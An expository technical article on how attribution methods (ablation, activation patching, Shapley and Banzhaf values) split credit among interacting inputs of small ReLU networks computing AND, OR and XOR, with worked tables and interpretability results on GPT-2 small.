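# Splitting credit for interacting features in AND, OR and XOR networks

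## What does it mean to credit the inputs of a gate?

Feature attribution gives each input of a model a number, its credit, for its share in the model's output on one case. People use it to explain neural networks, for instance to find out which pixels led a classifier to the label "cat". Credit describes how the model uses its inputs, not how those inputs relate to the label in the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that produce the true label from those that influence the model's prediction, and takes the model's behaviour as the standard.

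Credit is hard to split even in a small network, such as a circuit with a battery, a lamp and two switches. If the switches are wired in series, the lamp lights only when both are closed, which is the logical function AND. When both are closed and the lamp is on, how much did each switch contribute? If the switches are wired in parallel, one closed switch is enough to light the lamp, which is OR. The same question arises when both are closed.

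Giving each switch half the credit seems fair in both cases, since the two switches are interchangeable in either circuit, but it hides the difference between the circuits. In series, the lamp lights only when both switches are on, whereas in parallel either switch lights it alone and the other adds nothing. Someone who worries about a switch failing needs a different answer from someone who is splitting the electricity bill. Many staircases use a third circuit, XOR ("exclusive or"), with a switch at each end and a lamp that is on when exactly one of the two is up. When both switches are up, there is no light to share credit for, although either switch on its own would have lit the lamp.

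Attribution methods disagree about gates like these. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran six methods, one of them in two versions, on hand-built AND and OR networks with ten inputs, and measured how far the credits were from a set of reference credits. The mean squared error ranged from 0 (for two methods) to 0.355 on AND, and from 0 to 3.287 on OR. The reference credits came from replacing inputs with a baseline value, so an error of 0 means agreement with that procedure, which is one of several ways to assign credit. Some of the spread is estimation error. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling approximate the same quantity, yet their errors on AND were 0.355 and 0.010. With two or three inputs, the credits can be computed exactly, so any remaining disagreement comes from the definitions.

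### The gates as small networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. It passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Write $s$ for the sum of the inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. For two inputs, these networks compute the gates:

- AND $= \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$
- OR $= \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$
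- XOR $= \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$

Since $s$ can only be 0, 1 or 2, three rows are enough to check them.

| $s$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three-input versions need at most one more unit:

- AND3 $= \mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$
- OR3 $= \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$
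- XOR3 $= \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$

XOR3 outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, so three closed switches light the lamp and two do not.

| $s$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ | AND3 | OR3 | XOR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
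| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of these constructions is new. The two-input XOR network is a textbook example, which Jurafsky and Martin (2024) use in *Speech and Language Processing* to show why networks need more than one layer. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A linear model also fails. In *Deep Feedforward Networks*, Kang fits one to the four rows by least squares and gets a weight of 0 on both inputs and a constant output of 0.5. AND needs only one unit for any number of inputs $k$, which *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) writes as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-(k-1))$.

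*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proves general formulas for all three gates with any number of inputs. These reduce to the formulas above when every input is 0 or 1, and the proof covers only such inputs. The networks also produce outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, but those outputs have no logical meaning. For example, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, the sum is 1 and the XOR network outputs 1, as it does when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0.

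Setting the weights by hand matters because a trained network may solve its task with features other than the intended ones. In *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a network reached 100% training accuracy without using the central objects that were meant to matter. With a hand-set gate, a surprising credit can't be the result of something the network learned in training.

### From a network to a value function

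To measure an input's contribution, we need to know what the output would have been without it. But a network with two inputs can't run on only one, so the usual solution is to replace the absent input with a value called a baseline. For the gates, the natural baseline is 0, which represents an open switch, and the input to explain is all ones. Other baselines, such as an average over a data set, change how much credit each input gets.

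For a given network, input and baseline, the value $v(S)$ of a set $S$ of features is the network's output when the features in $S$ keep their input values and all the others are set to the baseline. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) bases its analysis on the same masked outputs. The function $v$ is called the value function, a term from cooperative game theory, where the features would be players and $v(S)$ the amount that a team $S$ can earn without the rest. For a two-input gate, $v$ has four values, one for each subset of the inputs.

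| Features present | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the truth table again, because with an all-ones input and a baseline of 0, the present features are the ones equal to 1. For any other input, the value function differs from the truth table. At (1,0), for example, input 2 already equals its baseline, so removing it changes nothing. AND then has the value 0 on all four subsets. OR and XOR both have the value 1 when input 1 is present and 0 otherwise, so they share a value function, and any method that works from $v$ alone must give them the same credits at that input. Credit therefore depends on the input and the baseline as well as the gate.

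The weights also no longer matter at this point. Jurafsky and Martin note that infinitely many sets of weights implement the same AND or OR, and all of them give the same table.

### The change from adding a feature, or two

The simplest thing to compute from $v$ is the change from adding one feature $i$ to a set $T$ that lacks it, $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$. This is the discrete derivative for a single feature. For a pair, with nothing else present, it is

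$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The derivative is the effect of adding input 1 when input 2 is present, minus its effect when input 2 is absent. In the AND gate, adding input 1 raises the output by 1 if input 2 is present and by 0 if it is absent, so the derivative is 1. In the OR gate, it raises the output by 0 if input 2 is present and by 1 if it is absent, so the derivative is −1. In the XOR gate, it lowers the output by 1 if input 2 is present and raises it by 1 if input 2 is absent, so the derivative is −2. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) likewise interpret a positive sign to mean that the presence of one feature raises the other's contribution, and a negative sign to mean that it lowers it.

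When a gate has a third input, the derivative for the pair of inputs 1 and 2 can depend on whether the third is present. The table gives the pair's derivative in both cases.

| | AND3 | OR3 | XOR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 absent | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Input 3 present | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the XOR3 column, inputs 1 and 2 cancel one another when input 3 is absent (−2) and reinforce one another by just as much when it is present (2). Their interaction depends on input 3, so a method that reports a single number for the pair has to combine the two values somehow.

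### Möbius coefficients

There is a way of writing $v$ that avoids this dependence on context. Start from the smallest sets and work upwards, and credit each set only with what the smaller sets inside it leave unexplained. The resulting number $m(S)$ is the Möbius coefficient of $S$, which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend:

$$m(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T).$$

For the empty set this is $v(\varnothing)$, which is 0 for all six gates. For a single feature it is the value of that feature alone. For a pair, substituting the smaller coefficients gives back the discrete derivative with nothing else present. Unrolling the definition for sets of any size produces a sum with alternating signs,

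$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. For three features it works out as $v$ of the triple, minus $v$ of the three pairs, plus $v$ of the three single features, minus $v(\varnothing)$. For AND3 that is $1 - 0 + 0 - 0 = 1$, for OR3 it is $1 - 3 + 3 - 0 = 1$, and for XOR3 it is $1 - 0 + 3 - 0 = 4$. The previous table provides a check, since the triple's coefficient must equal the pair derivative with input 3 present minus the one with input 3 absent. The differences are $1-0$, $0-(-1)$ and $2-(-2)$, which agree.

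All the gates are symmetric, so the coefficient depends only on the size of the set.

| Gate | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | |
| OR | 1 | −1 | |
| XOR | 1 | −2 | |
| AND3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) explains the coefficient as the additional benefit from the features in $S$ working together, compared with what they achieve alone or in smaller groups. This explanation fits AND well. It needs some care with OR, where each input alone is worth 1, the two together are also worth 1, and the −1 on the pair removes the double counting. It fits OR3 badly, because the triple has a coefficient of +1, just as in AND3, even though any one input achieves as much alone as all three do together. The three single features contribute 3, the three pairs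 subtract 3, and the triple adds 1 to give the correct output. A positive coefficient on a large set can therefore be a correction to an earlier correction, so it doesn't prove that the features cooperate in the everyday sense. The corrections are larger in XOR3, where the single features contribute 3, the pairs −6 and the triple 4, for an output of 1.

### Why the coefficients describe the gate completely

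For any set $T$, the unanimity function $u_T$ is 1 when all members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. It is the AND of the members of $T$. Moving the sum in the definition of $m(S)$ to the other side shows that $v(S)$ equals the sum of $m(T)$ over all the sets $T$ contained in $S$. Those are exactly the sets for which $u_T(S) = 1$. Hence

$$v = \sum_{T} m(T)\, u_T,$$

and every value function, whatever network it came from, is a weighted sum of ANDs with the Möbius coefficients as the weights. Only one set of weights works, since the definition determines them one after another from the smallest set up. With two inputs, four values go in and four coefficients come out, and nothing gets lost on the way.

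On inputs that are 0 or 1, the AND of several inputs is their product, so the decomposition turns into school algebra. OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and XOR is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. XOR3 is

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) + 4x_1x_2x_3.$$

The coefficients follow from the same algebra. OR is 1 minus the product of the terms $(1 - x_i)$, because that product is 1 only when every input is 0. Multiplying it out gives alternating coefficients of 1 and −1. For XOR, the terms are $(1 - 2x_i)$, which equal 1 for an input of 0 and −1 for an input of 1. Their product is −1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and +1 otherwise, so XOR is half of 1 minus the product. A set of size $k$ then has the coefficient $(-2)^{k-1}$, which doubles in magnitude with every added input.

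The Möbius coefficients can be read directly from the networks' weights when there are two inputs, but not when there are three. For two inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is $x_1 + x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ is the AND of the pair, so the weights 1 and −2 in the XOR network are its Möbius coefficients. For three inputs, as $s$ goes from 0 to 3, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 2, while the number of complete pairs is 0, 0, 1 and 3. The unit therefore equals the sum of the three pair products minus the triple product. Substituting this into the XOR3 network gives the triple a coefficient of $2 + 2 = 4$, although no weight in the network is 4. In OR3 the triple has a coefficient of 1, although the network has no unit for the triple.

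### Four requirements on a division of credit

We can use the coefficients to say what a reasonable division of credit should look like. Four requirements recur throughout the literature, and Tsai and colleagues state them for both single features and sets of features.

- **Efficiency:** all credits sum to $v(\text{all features}) - v(\text{no features})$. That total is 1 for AND, OR and the three-input gates, and 0 for XOR.
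- **Symmetry:** interchangeable features get equal credit. Swapping two inputs changes nothing in any of the six gates, so all inputs of a gate must come out equal.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never matters gets nothing. Input 2 of the AND gate at (1,0) is an example.
- **Linearity:** the credit for a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of the credits.

The four requirements go back to Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records a version with only three, in which the efficiency condition also covers features that never matter. Under that condition, the credits within any group that accounts for the whole of $v$ must add up to the group's value. If input 2 never matters, the full set and the full set without input 2 both account for the whole of $v$, so their credits add up to the same total and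 input 2 gets 0. Some attribution methods fail at least one of the four requirements, most often efficiency.

The rule must be linear, and every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity functions, so the rule's credit for the unanimity functions determines its credit for every network. In the unanimity function of a single feature, every other feature is a dummy, so by efficiency that feature receives the whole unit. The credit for AND, the two switches in series, therefore determines the credit for the other two gates. In OR, each input receives 1 minus its credit for AND, and in XOR it receives 1 minus twice that credit.

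When only single features receive credit, exactly one rule satisfies the four requirements. Tsai and colleagues point out that many rules satisfy all four once pairs and triples can have their own scores. The choice of method doesn't change the coefficients, which are 1 for the pair in an AND gate, −1 for the pair in an OR gate, and 4 for the triple in XOR3. It determines which features or sets receive the credit for each of these coefficients.

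## What does removing one input at a time show?

The simplest way to find out how much an input matters is to switch it off and watch the output. This is single-feature ablation: replace one feature by its baseline value, keep the rest, and record the change. If $N$ is the set of all features, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

We can also start from the other end, with every feature at its baseline, and give one feature its actual value. The credit is then

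$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

We call the two tests removal and addition. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that withhold features from a model, lists several well-known methods under removal, including occlusion, which covers up part of an image. Addition is less common and mainly helps select features. Each test needs only one run of the network per feature, plus one for the starting point.

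In a two-input gate, removing an input gives its effect when the other input is on, and adding it gives its effect when the other is off. The pair's discrete derivative is the first effect minus the second. The table lists the removal and addition credits for all six gates.

| Gate | Removal, each input | Sum | Addition, each input | Sum | True change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
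| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| XOR3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the twelve sums equals the true change. For the two-input gates, the errors of removal and addition are equal and opposite. This does not hold with three inputs. On AND3, the removal sum is 2 too high and the addition sum is 1 too low, and on XOR3 both sums are 2 too high.

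### Why the sums come out wrong

The output at the full input is the sum of all the Möbius coefficients. Taking feature $i$ away also takes away the coefficient of every set that contains $i$, because those sets are no longer complete. Removal therefore returns

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T),$$

while addition returns only the feature's own coefficient, $m(\{i\})$. A pair's coefficient goes into the removal credit of both members, and a triple's coefficient goes in three times. Summed over all features, removal counts each $m(T)$ once per member of $T$, and addition leaves out every joint effect.

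Removing one input at a time counts the pair's coefficient twice, which can make the sum too large or too small. In AND, the pair's coefficient is 1, so the sum is 2, which is too large. In OR, each input contributes 1, and the −1 that corrects for double counting is included twice, so the sum is 0, which is too small. In XOR, the pair's coefficient is −2, so the sum is $1 + 1 - 2 - 2 = -2$.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove these formulas for any value function. One of their examples is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, which equals 5 when every input is 1. Adding one feature at a time to a baseline of 0 gives each feature a credit of 1, for a total of 3. Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives credits of 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 8.

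The two tests can even give opposite signs, as they do on XOR. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. Adding "but" to the baseline lowered the score, and so did removing it from the full sentence. The word reads as negative by itself, but in the sentence it helps to reverse the effect of "bad".

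Agreement between the tests doesn't rule out joint effects either. On XOR3, both tests give each input 1, as they would for the plain sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The joint effects cancel within each removal credit, since $1 - 2 - 2 + 4 = 1$. They show up only in the output with all three inputs present, which is 1, while the sum gives 3. With three inputs, checking this total always reveals joint effects that the tests miss, because the two tests together run the network on all eight subsets. With four inputs, neither test runs the network with exactly two features present, so both tests and the check on the total can miss joint effects.

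*Explaining by Removing* points out that removal and addition fail only one of the four requirements on a division of credit, efficiency. The survey also explains removal's failure with an additive model that matches the network at the full input and at the inputs with one feature missing. The removal credits are this model's slopes. At the baseline, the model outputs $1 - 2 = -1$ for AND and $1 - 0 = 1$ for OR, but the true output is 0 for both.

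### Saturation

Removal's failure on OR is a long-known problem in the neural network literature, called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a small network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. For nonnegative inputs, it computes the same function as the OR network built from two ReLUs. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. The gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change in an input, is also 0 there, because the output is flat wherever the inputs sum to more than 1. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that methods which perturb one input at a time may underestimate features whose contribution has saturated.

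Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers, so that the credits sum to the change in output. In the example, with a reference of 0, the number going into the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the number coming out falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's basic rule for ReLUs spreads that change evenly and gives each input 1/2. The credits now have the correct total, but the same rule also gives each input of the AND network 1/2, so the credits no longer differ between the two gates.

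### The same asymmetry inside language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models run these tests on components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. They take the baseline from a second, "corrupted" prompt. On the indirect-object task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice". Removal, called noising, runs the original prompt but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. Addition, called denoising, runs the corrupted prompt but restores one component's original activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observed that noising finds both inputs of an AND, while denoising finds both inputs of an OR.

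*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the asymmetry to sort the connections in a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a task. It adds a third gate, ADDER, which sums its inputs, so they have no joint effect. Noising recovers all AND and ADDER connections, and denoising recovers all OR and ADDER connections. A connection that only noising finds is therefore classed as AND, one that only denoising finds as OR, and one that both find as ADDER. The scheme does not include XOR, and it would misclassify XOR connections as ADDER because XOR inputs have an effect in both tests.

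Researchers tested this on GPT-2 small with three circuit-finding methods. For each receiving component, they removed one or two incoming connections at random, 30 times, and measured the change in the model's output distribution. For AND, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR, removing one changed it little, and for ADDER, removing two changed it much more than removing one. The AND, OR and ADDER labels came from single interventions, so only the two-connection results are an independent check.

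The second experiment measured how much circuits varied between runs. A greedy search with noising drops the first OR input it tries, because the output stays the same, and then has to keep the other, so the circuit depends on the search order. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows how much larger the average count on the indirect-object task was for noising alone than for noising and denoising combined.

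| Circuit size | ACDC (greedy search) | EAP (gradient estimate) | EdgePruning (learned mask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 connections | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 5,000 connections | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EAP varies least, as expected, because it scores each connection with all the others in place and so always misses both OR inputs. The combined circuits are more stable but reproduce the model's output no better than circuits from noising alone.

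Real components behave only roughly like these gates. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) treat one component as the first input of a two-input gate and everything that bypasses that component as the second. They prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which is the discrete derivative for this pair. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Restoring one "name mover" head, which copies the right name to the output, raised this preference by 2.575, more than any of the other 143 heads. Corrupting the same head in a normal run lowered it by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281, and the head fell from first place to twelfth. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the pattern of an AND gate, with almost no effect under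 denoising and a clear one under noising.

But a negative interaction doesn't show which components can stand in for one another. Four "backup" heads behave like name movers and have negative interactions, which suggests an OR gate between the two groups. If there were one, disabling the name movers should make the backups matter more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, for three of the four backups, disabling the name movers changed the backup's effect by at most 0.02.

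### What ablation gets right

Ablating an input shows whether the output would have changed without it. When a lamp is wired to two closed switches in parallel, opening either one leaves the lamp on, so both switches correctly score 0. When the switches are in series, opening either one turns the lamp off, so both correctly score 1. The series scores sum to 2 because both switches are necessary. These scores are what someone needs to predict whether the lamp would stay on if one switch failed. They are not shares of the output, and a score of 0 does not prove that the network ignores the input.

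Even as a statement about causes, though, the 0 for OR is awkward. The lamp is on because of the switches, yet by this test neither switch is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by allowing other changes first. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the input in question. The input's degree of responsibility is then

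$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if no such set of changes exists. The full definition adds a condition to make sure that the input, and not the other changes, is what makes the difference.

In the OR gate, we have to open one switch before the lamp depends on the other, so $k = 1$ and each input gets 1/2. In OR3, we have to open two, so each input gets 1/3. In AND and AND3, the outcome already depends on every input, so each gets 1. Each input also gets 1 in XOR and XOR3, because changing any single input flips the output. Unlike removal, the measure has no sign, so it gives the inputs of XOR and AND the same scores.

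The OR credits sum to 1, but degrees of responsibility don't always do so. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6 and the total is 11/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has responsibility 1, and the total is 6.

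The measure also depends on more than the truth table. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, it is an OR gate, and each throw gets 1/2. If the model also records that Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw gets 0. Suzy's gets 1, or 1/2 if we rule out the hypothetical case in which Billy throws and misses. In both models the bottle breaks whenever at least one of them throws.

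### Removing two inputs at once

Removing both inputs together exposes the OR gate more directly. The credit for the pair is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{1,2\})$, which counts exactly once each coefficient that involves at least one of the two inputs.

| Gate | Removing input 1, plus removing input 2 | Removing both together |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | −2 | 0 |
| AND3 | 2 | 1 |
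| OR3 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR3 | 2 | 0 |

Removing both inputs of the OR gate turns the lamp off, although removing either one alone did nothing. The joint effect is 1 for both OR and AND, so we need to compare it with the single removals to tell the gates apart. Removing the pair has a larger effect than the two single removals combined in OR, and a smaller one in AND. The second column minus the third is the pair's discrete derivative with any remaining input present.

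Removing two inputs at a time still fails on OR3, where three parallel switches control a lamp. With any two removed, the third keeps the lamp on, so the switches' effect appears only when all three are removed. The number of sets to test also grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a function that any one of three heads can perform.

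Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of redundancy on the indirect-object task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Disabling the three name mover heads lowered GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Disabling them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that examines one component at a time in the intact model. The OR gate is a small example, since removing one input at a time gives each input zero credit, the same as an input that never matters.

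To avoid testing every combination, Gong and colleagues first disable a chosen set of components, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining component grows. In the OR gate, the removal credit of input 2 rises from 0 to 1 once input 1 is off. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this growth placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. But the method depends on knowing which components to disable first. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

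## How do the Shapley and Banzhaf values divide a joint effect?

Removal measures an input's effect with every other input on, and addition measures it with every other input off. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the effect over every on/off combination of the other inputs, including these two. They differ only in the weight they give each combination.

### Random orders and coin flips

For the Shapley value, all features start at their baselines and are switched on one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is switched on. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses the same procedure to find what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random.

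Two inputs have only two orders. For the AND gate they give:

| Order | Input 1 adds | Input 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two switches in series form an AND gate. The second switch to close lights the lamp and gets all the credit for that order, so each switch averages 1/2 over the two orders. In an OR gate, the first switch to close lights the lamp and gets all the credit, so the average is again 1/2 each. In an XOR gate, the first switch turns the lamp on (+1) and the second turns it off (−1), so each switch averages 0.

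With more features, many orders put the same set $S$ ahead of feature $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $n!$ orders in total. The Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The Banzhaf value does without the order. Flip a fair coin for each of the other features to decide whether it is present, then record the change from adding feature $i$. Every set of other features is equally likely, so

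$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Lionel Penrose devised this measure in 1946 to quantify voting power. John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to argue that the voting system of the Nassau County board in New York was unfair, because by his count three of its six members could never change a result.

In a two-input gate, the other input is present half the time under either procedure, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree, and both equal the average of the removal and addition credits. With three inputs they can differ. The random order used for the Shapley value is equally likely to put zero, one or two inputs ahead of a given input, while the coin flips used for the Banzhaf value include exactly one of the other two inputs half the time. The last three columns below show how much an input adds when zero, one or two others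 are present.

| Other inputs present | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | AND3 | OR3 | XOR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An input's credit is the sum of its effects, each multiplied by its weight. In XOR3, the Shapley value is $1/3 - 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/3$ and the Banzhaf value is $1/4 - 1/2 + 1/4 = 0$. The input lowers the output when exactly one other input is on, and the Banzhaf coin flips produce that case half the time, which cancels the other two cases.

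| Gate | Shapley, each input | Sum | Banzhaf, each input | Sum | True change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| OR3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| XOR3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley credits always have the correct total. The Banzhaf credits have it for the two-input gates but not for the three-input ones.

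### The share of each Möbius coefficient

Both values are linear, so it is enough to know how they treat the unanimity function of a set $T$ with $t$ members. Adding a member of $T$ changes this function only if all the other members are already present. In a random order, that means the member comes last of the $t$, which has probability $1/t$. With coin flips, it means that the other $t-1$ coins all came up heads, which has probability $1/2^{t-1}$. Features outside $T$ make no difference. For any value function, then,

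$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}.$$

The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the features in its set. The Banzhaf value does the same for single features and pairs, but it gives each feature in a triple only a quarter of the coefficient, which leaves a quarter unassigned. XOR3 has coefficients of 1 for each input, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. Each input belongs to two pairs and the triple, so its Shapley value is $1 - 2 + 4/3 = 1/3$ and its Banzhaf value is $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, as before.

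The gap widens quickly as the number of inputs grows. In an AND gate with $n$ inputs, each input gets $1/n$ under Shapley and $1/2^{n-1}$ under Banzhaf. OR gates give the same credits, because an input matters only when all the others are absent, which is as likely as all of them being present. With ten inputs, the credits are 1/10 and 1/512, and the Banzhaf credits add up to about 2% of the output. For XOR gates with two or more inputs, the Banzhaf value is always 0, while the Shapley value is $1/n$ when $n$ is odd and 0 when $n$ is even.

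Banzhaf totals can also be too large. One of Shapley's examples is a market in which one trader owns a left glove, two traders own a right glove each, and only a matched pair is worth a dollar. With the left glove as input 3, this is a circuit with one switch in series with a parallel pair, or $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$. The Shapley value of the left glove is $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$, and each right glove gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. The Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. This sum is too large because the Banzhaf values leave out part of the triple's coefficient, which is negative.

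Both values belong to the same family as removal and addition. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, study a weighted Banzhaf value in which each feature is present independently with a probability of its own. If that probability is $p$ for every feature, each member of a set of size $t$ receives $p^{t-1}$ of the coefficient. Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value. As $p$ approaches 1 the result approaches the removal credit, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the addition credit. The Shapley value is the average over all $p$ from 0 to 1, since

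$$\int_0^1 p^{t-1}\,dp = \frac{1}{t}.$$

In XOR3, if each of the other two inputs is on with probability $p$, the expected effect of an input is $(1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p) + p^2 = (1-2p)^2$. This is 0 at $p = 1/2$ and positive everywhere else. The methods give different values because they use different values of $p$. Banzhaf uses $p = 1/2$, which gives 0. Shapley averages over all $p$ from 0 to 1, which gives 1/3. Removal uses $p = 1$ and addition uses $p = 0$, and both give 1.

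### Why AND and OR get the same credit

For AND, the expected effect of an input is $p$, and for OR it is $1-p$. The curves are mirror images, so they have the same average and the same height at $p = 1/2$. More generally, OR is AND with "on" and "off" exchanged. The OR gate's output with a set $S$ present is 1 minus the AND gate's output with only the features outside $S$ present. An input therefore has the same effect in one gate with a given set of the others present as in the other gate with that set absent and the rest present. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both weight these two situations equally, so each gives an input the same credit in AND as in OR, for any number of inputs.

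Choosing another $p$ would give the two gates different scores. At $p = 0.9$, for instance, each input gets 0.9 in the AND gate and 0.1 in the OR gate. This might make sense if we know that switches are closed 90% of the time, but there is no reason in the gate itself to choose 0.9 over 0.1, and choosing 0.1 would reverse the two scores.

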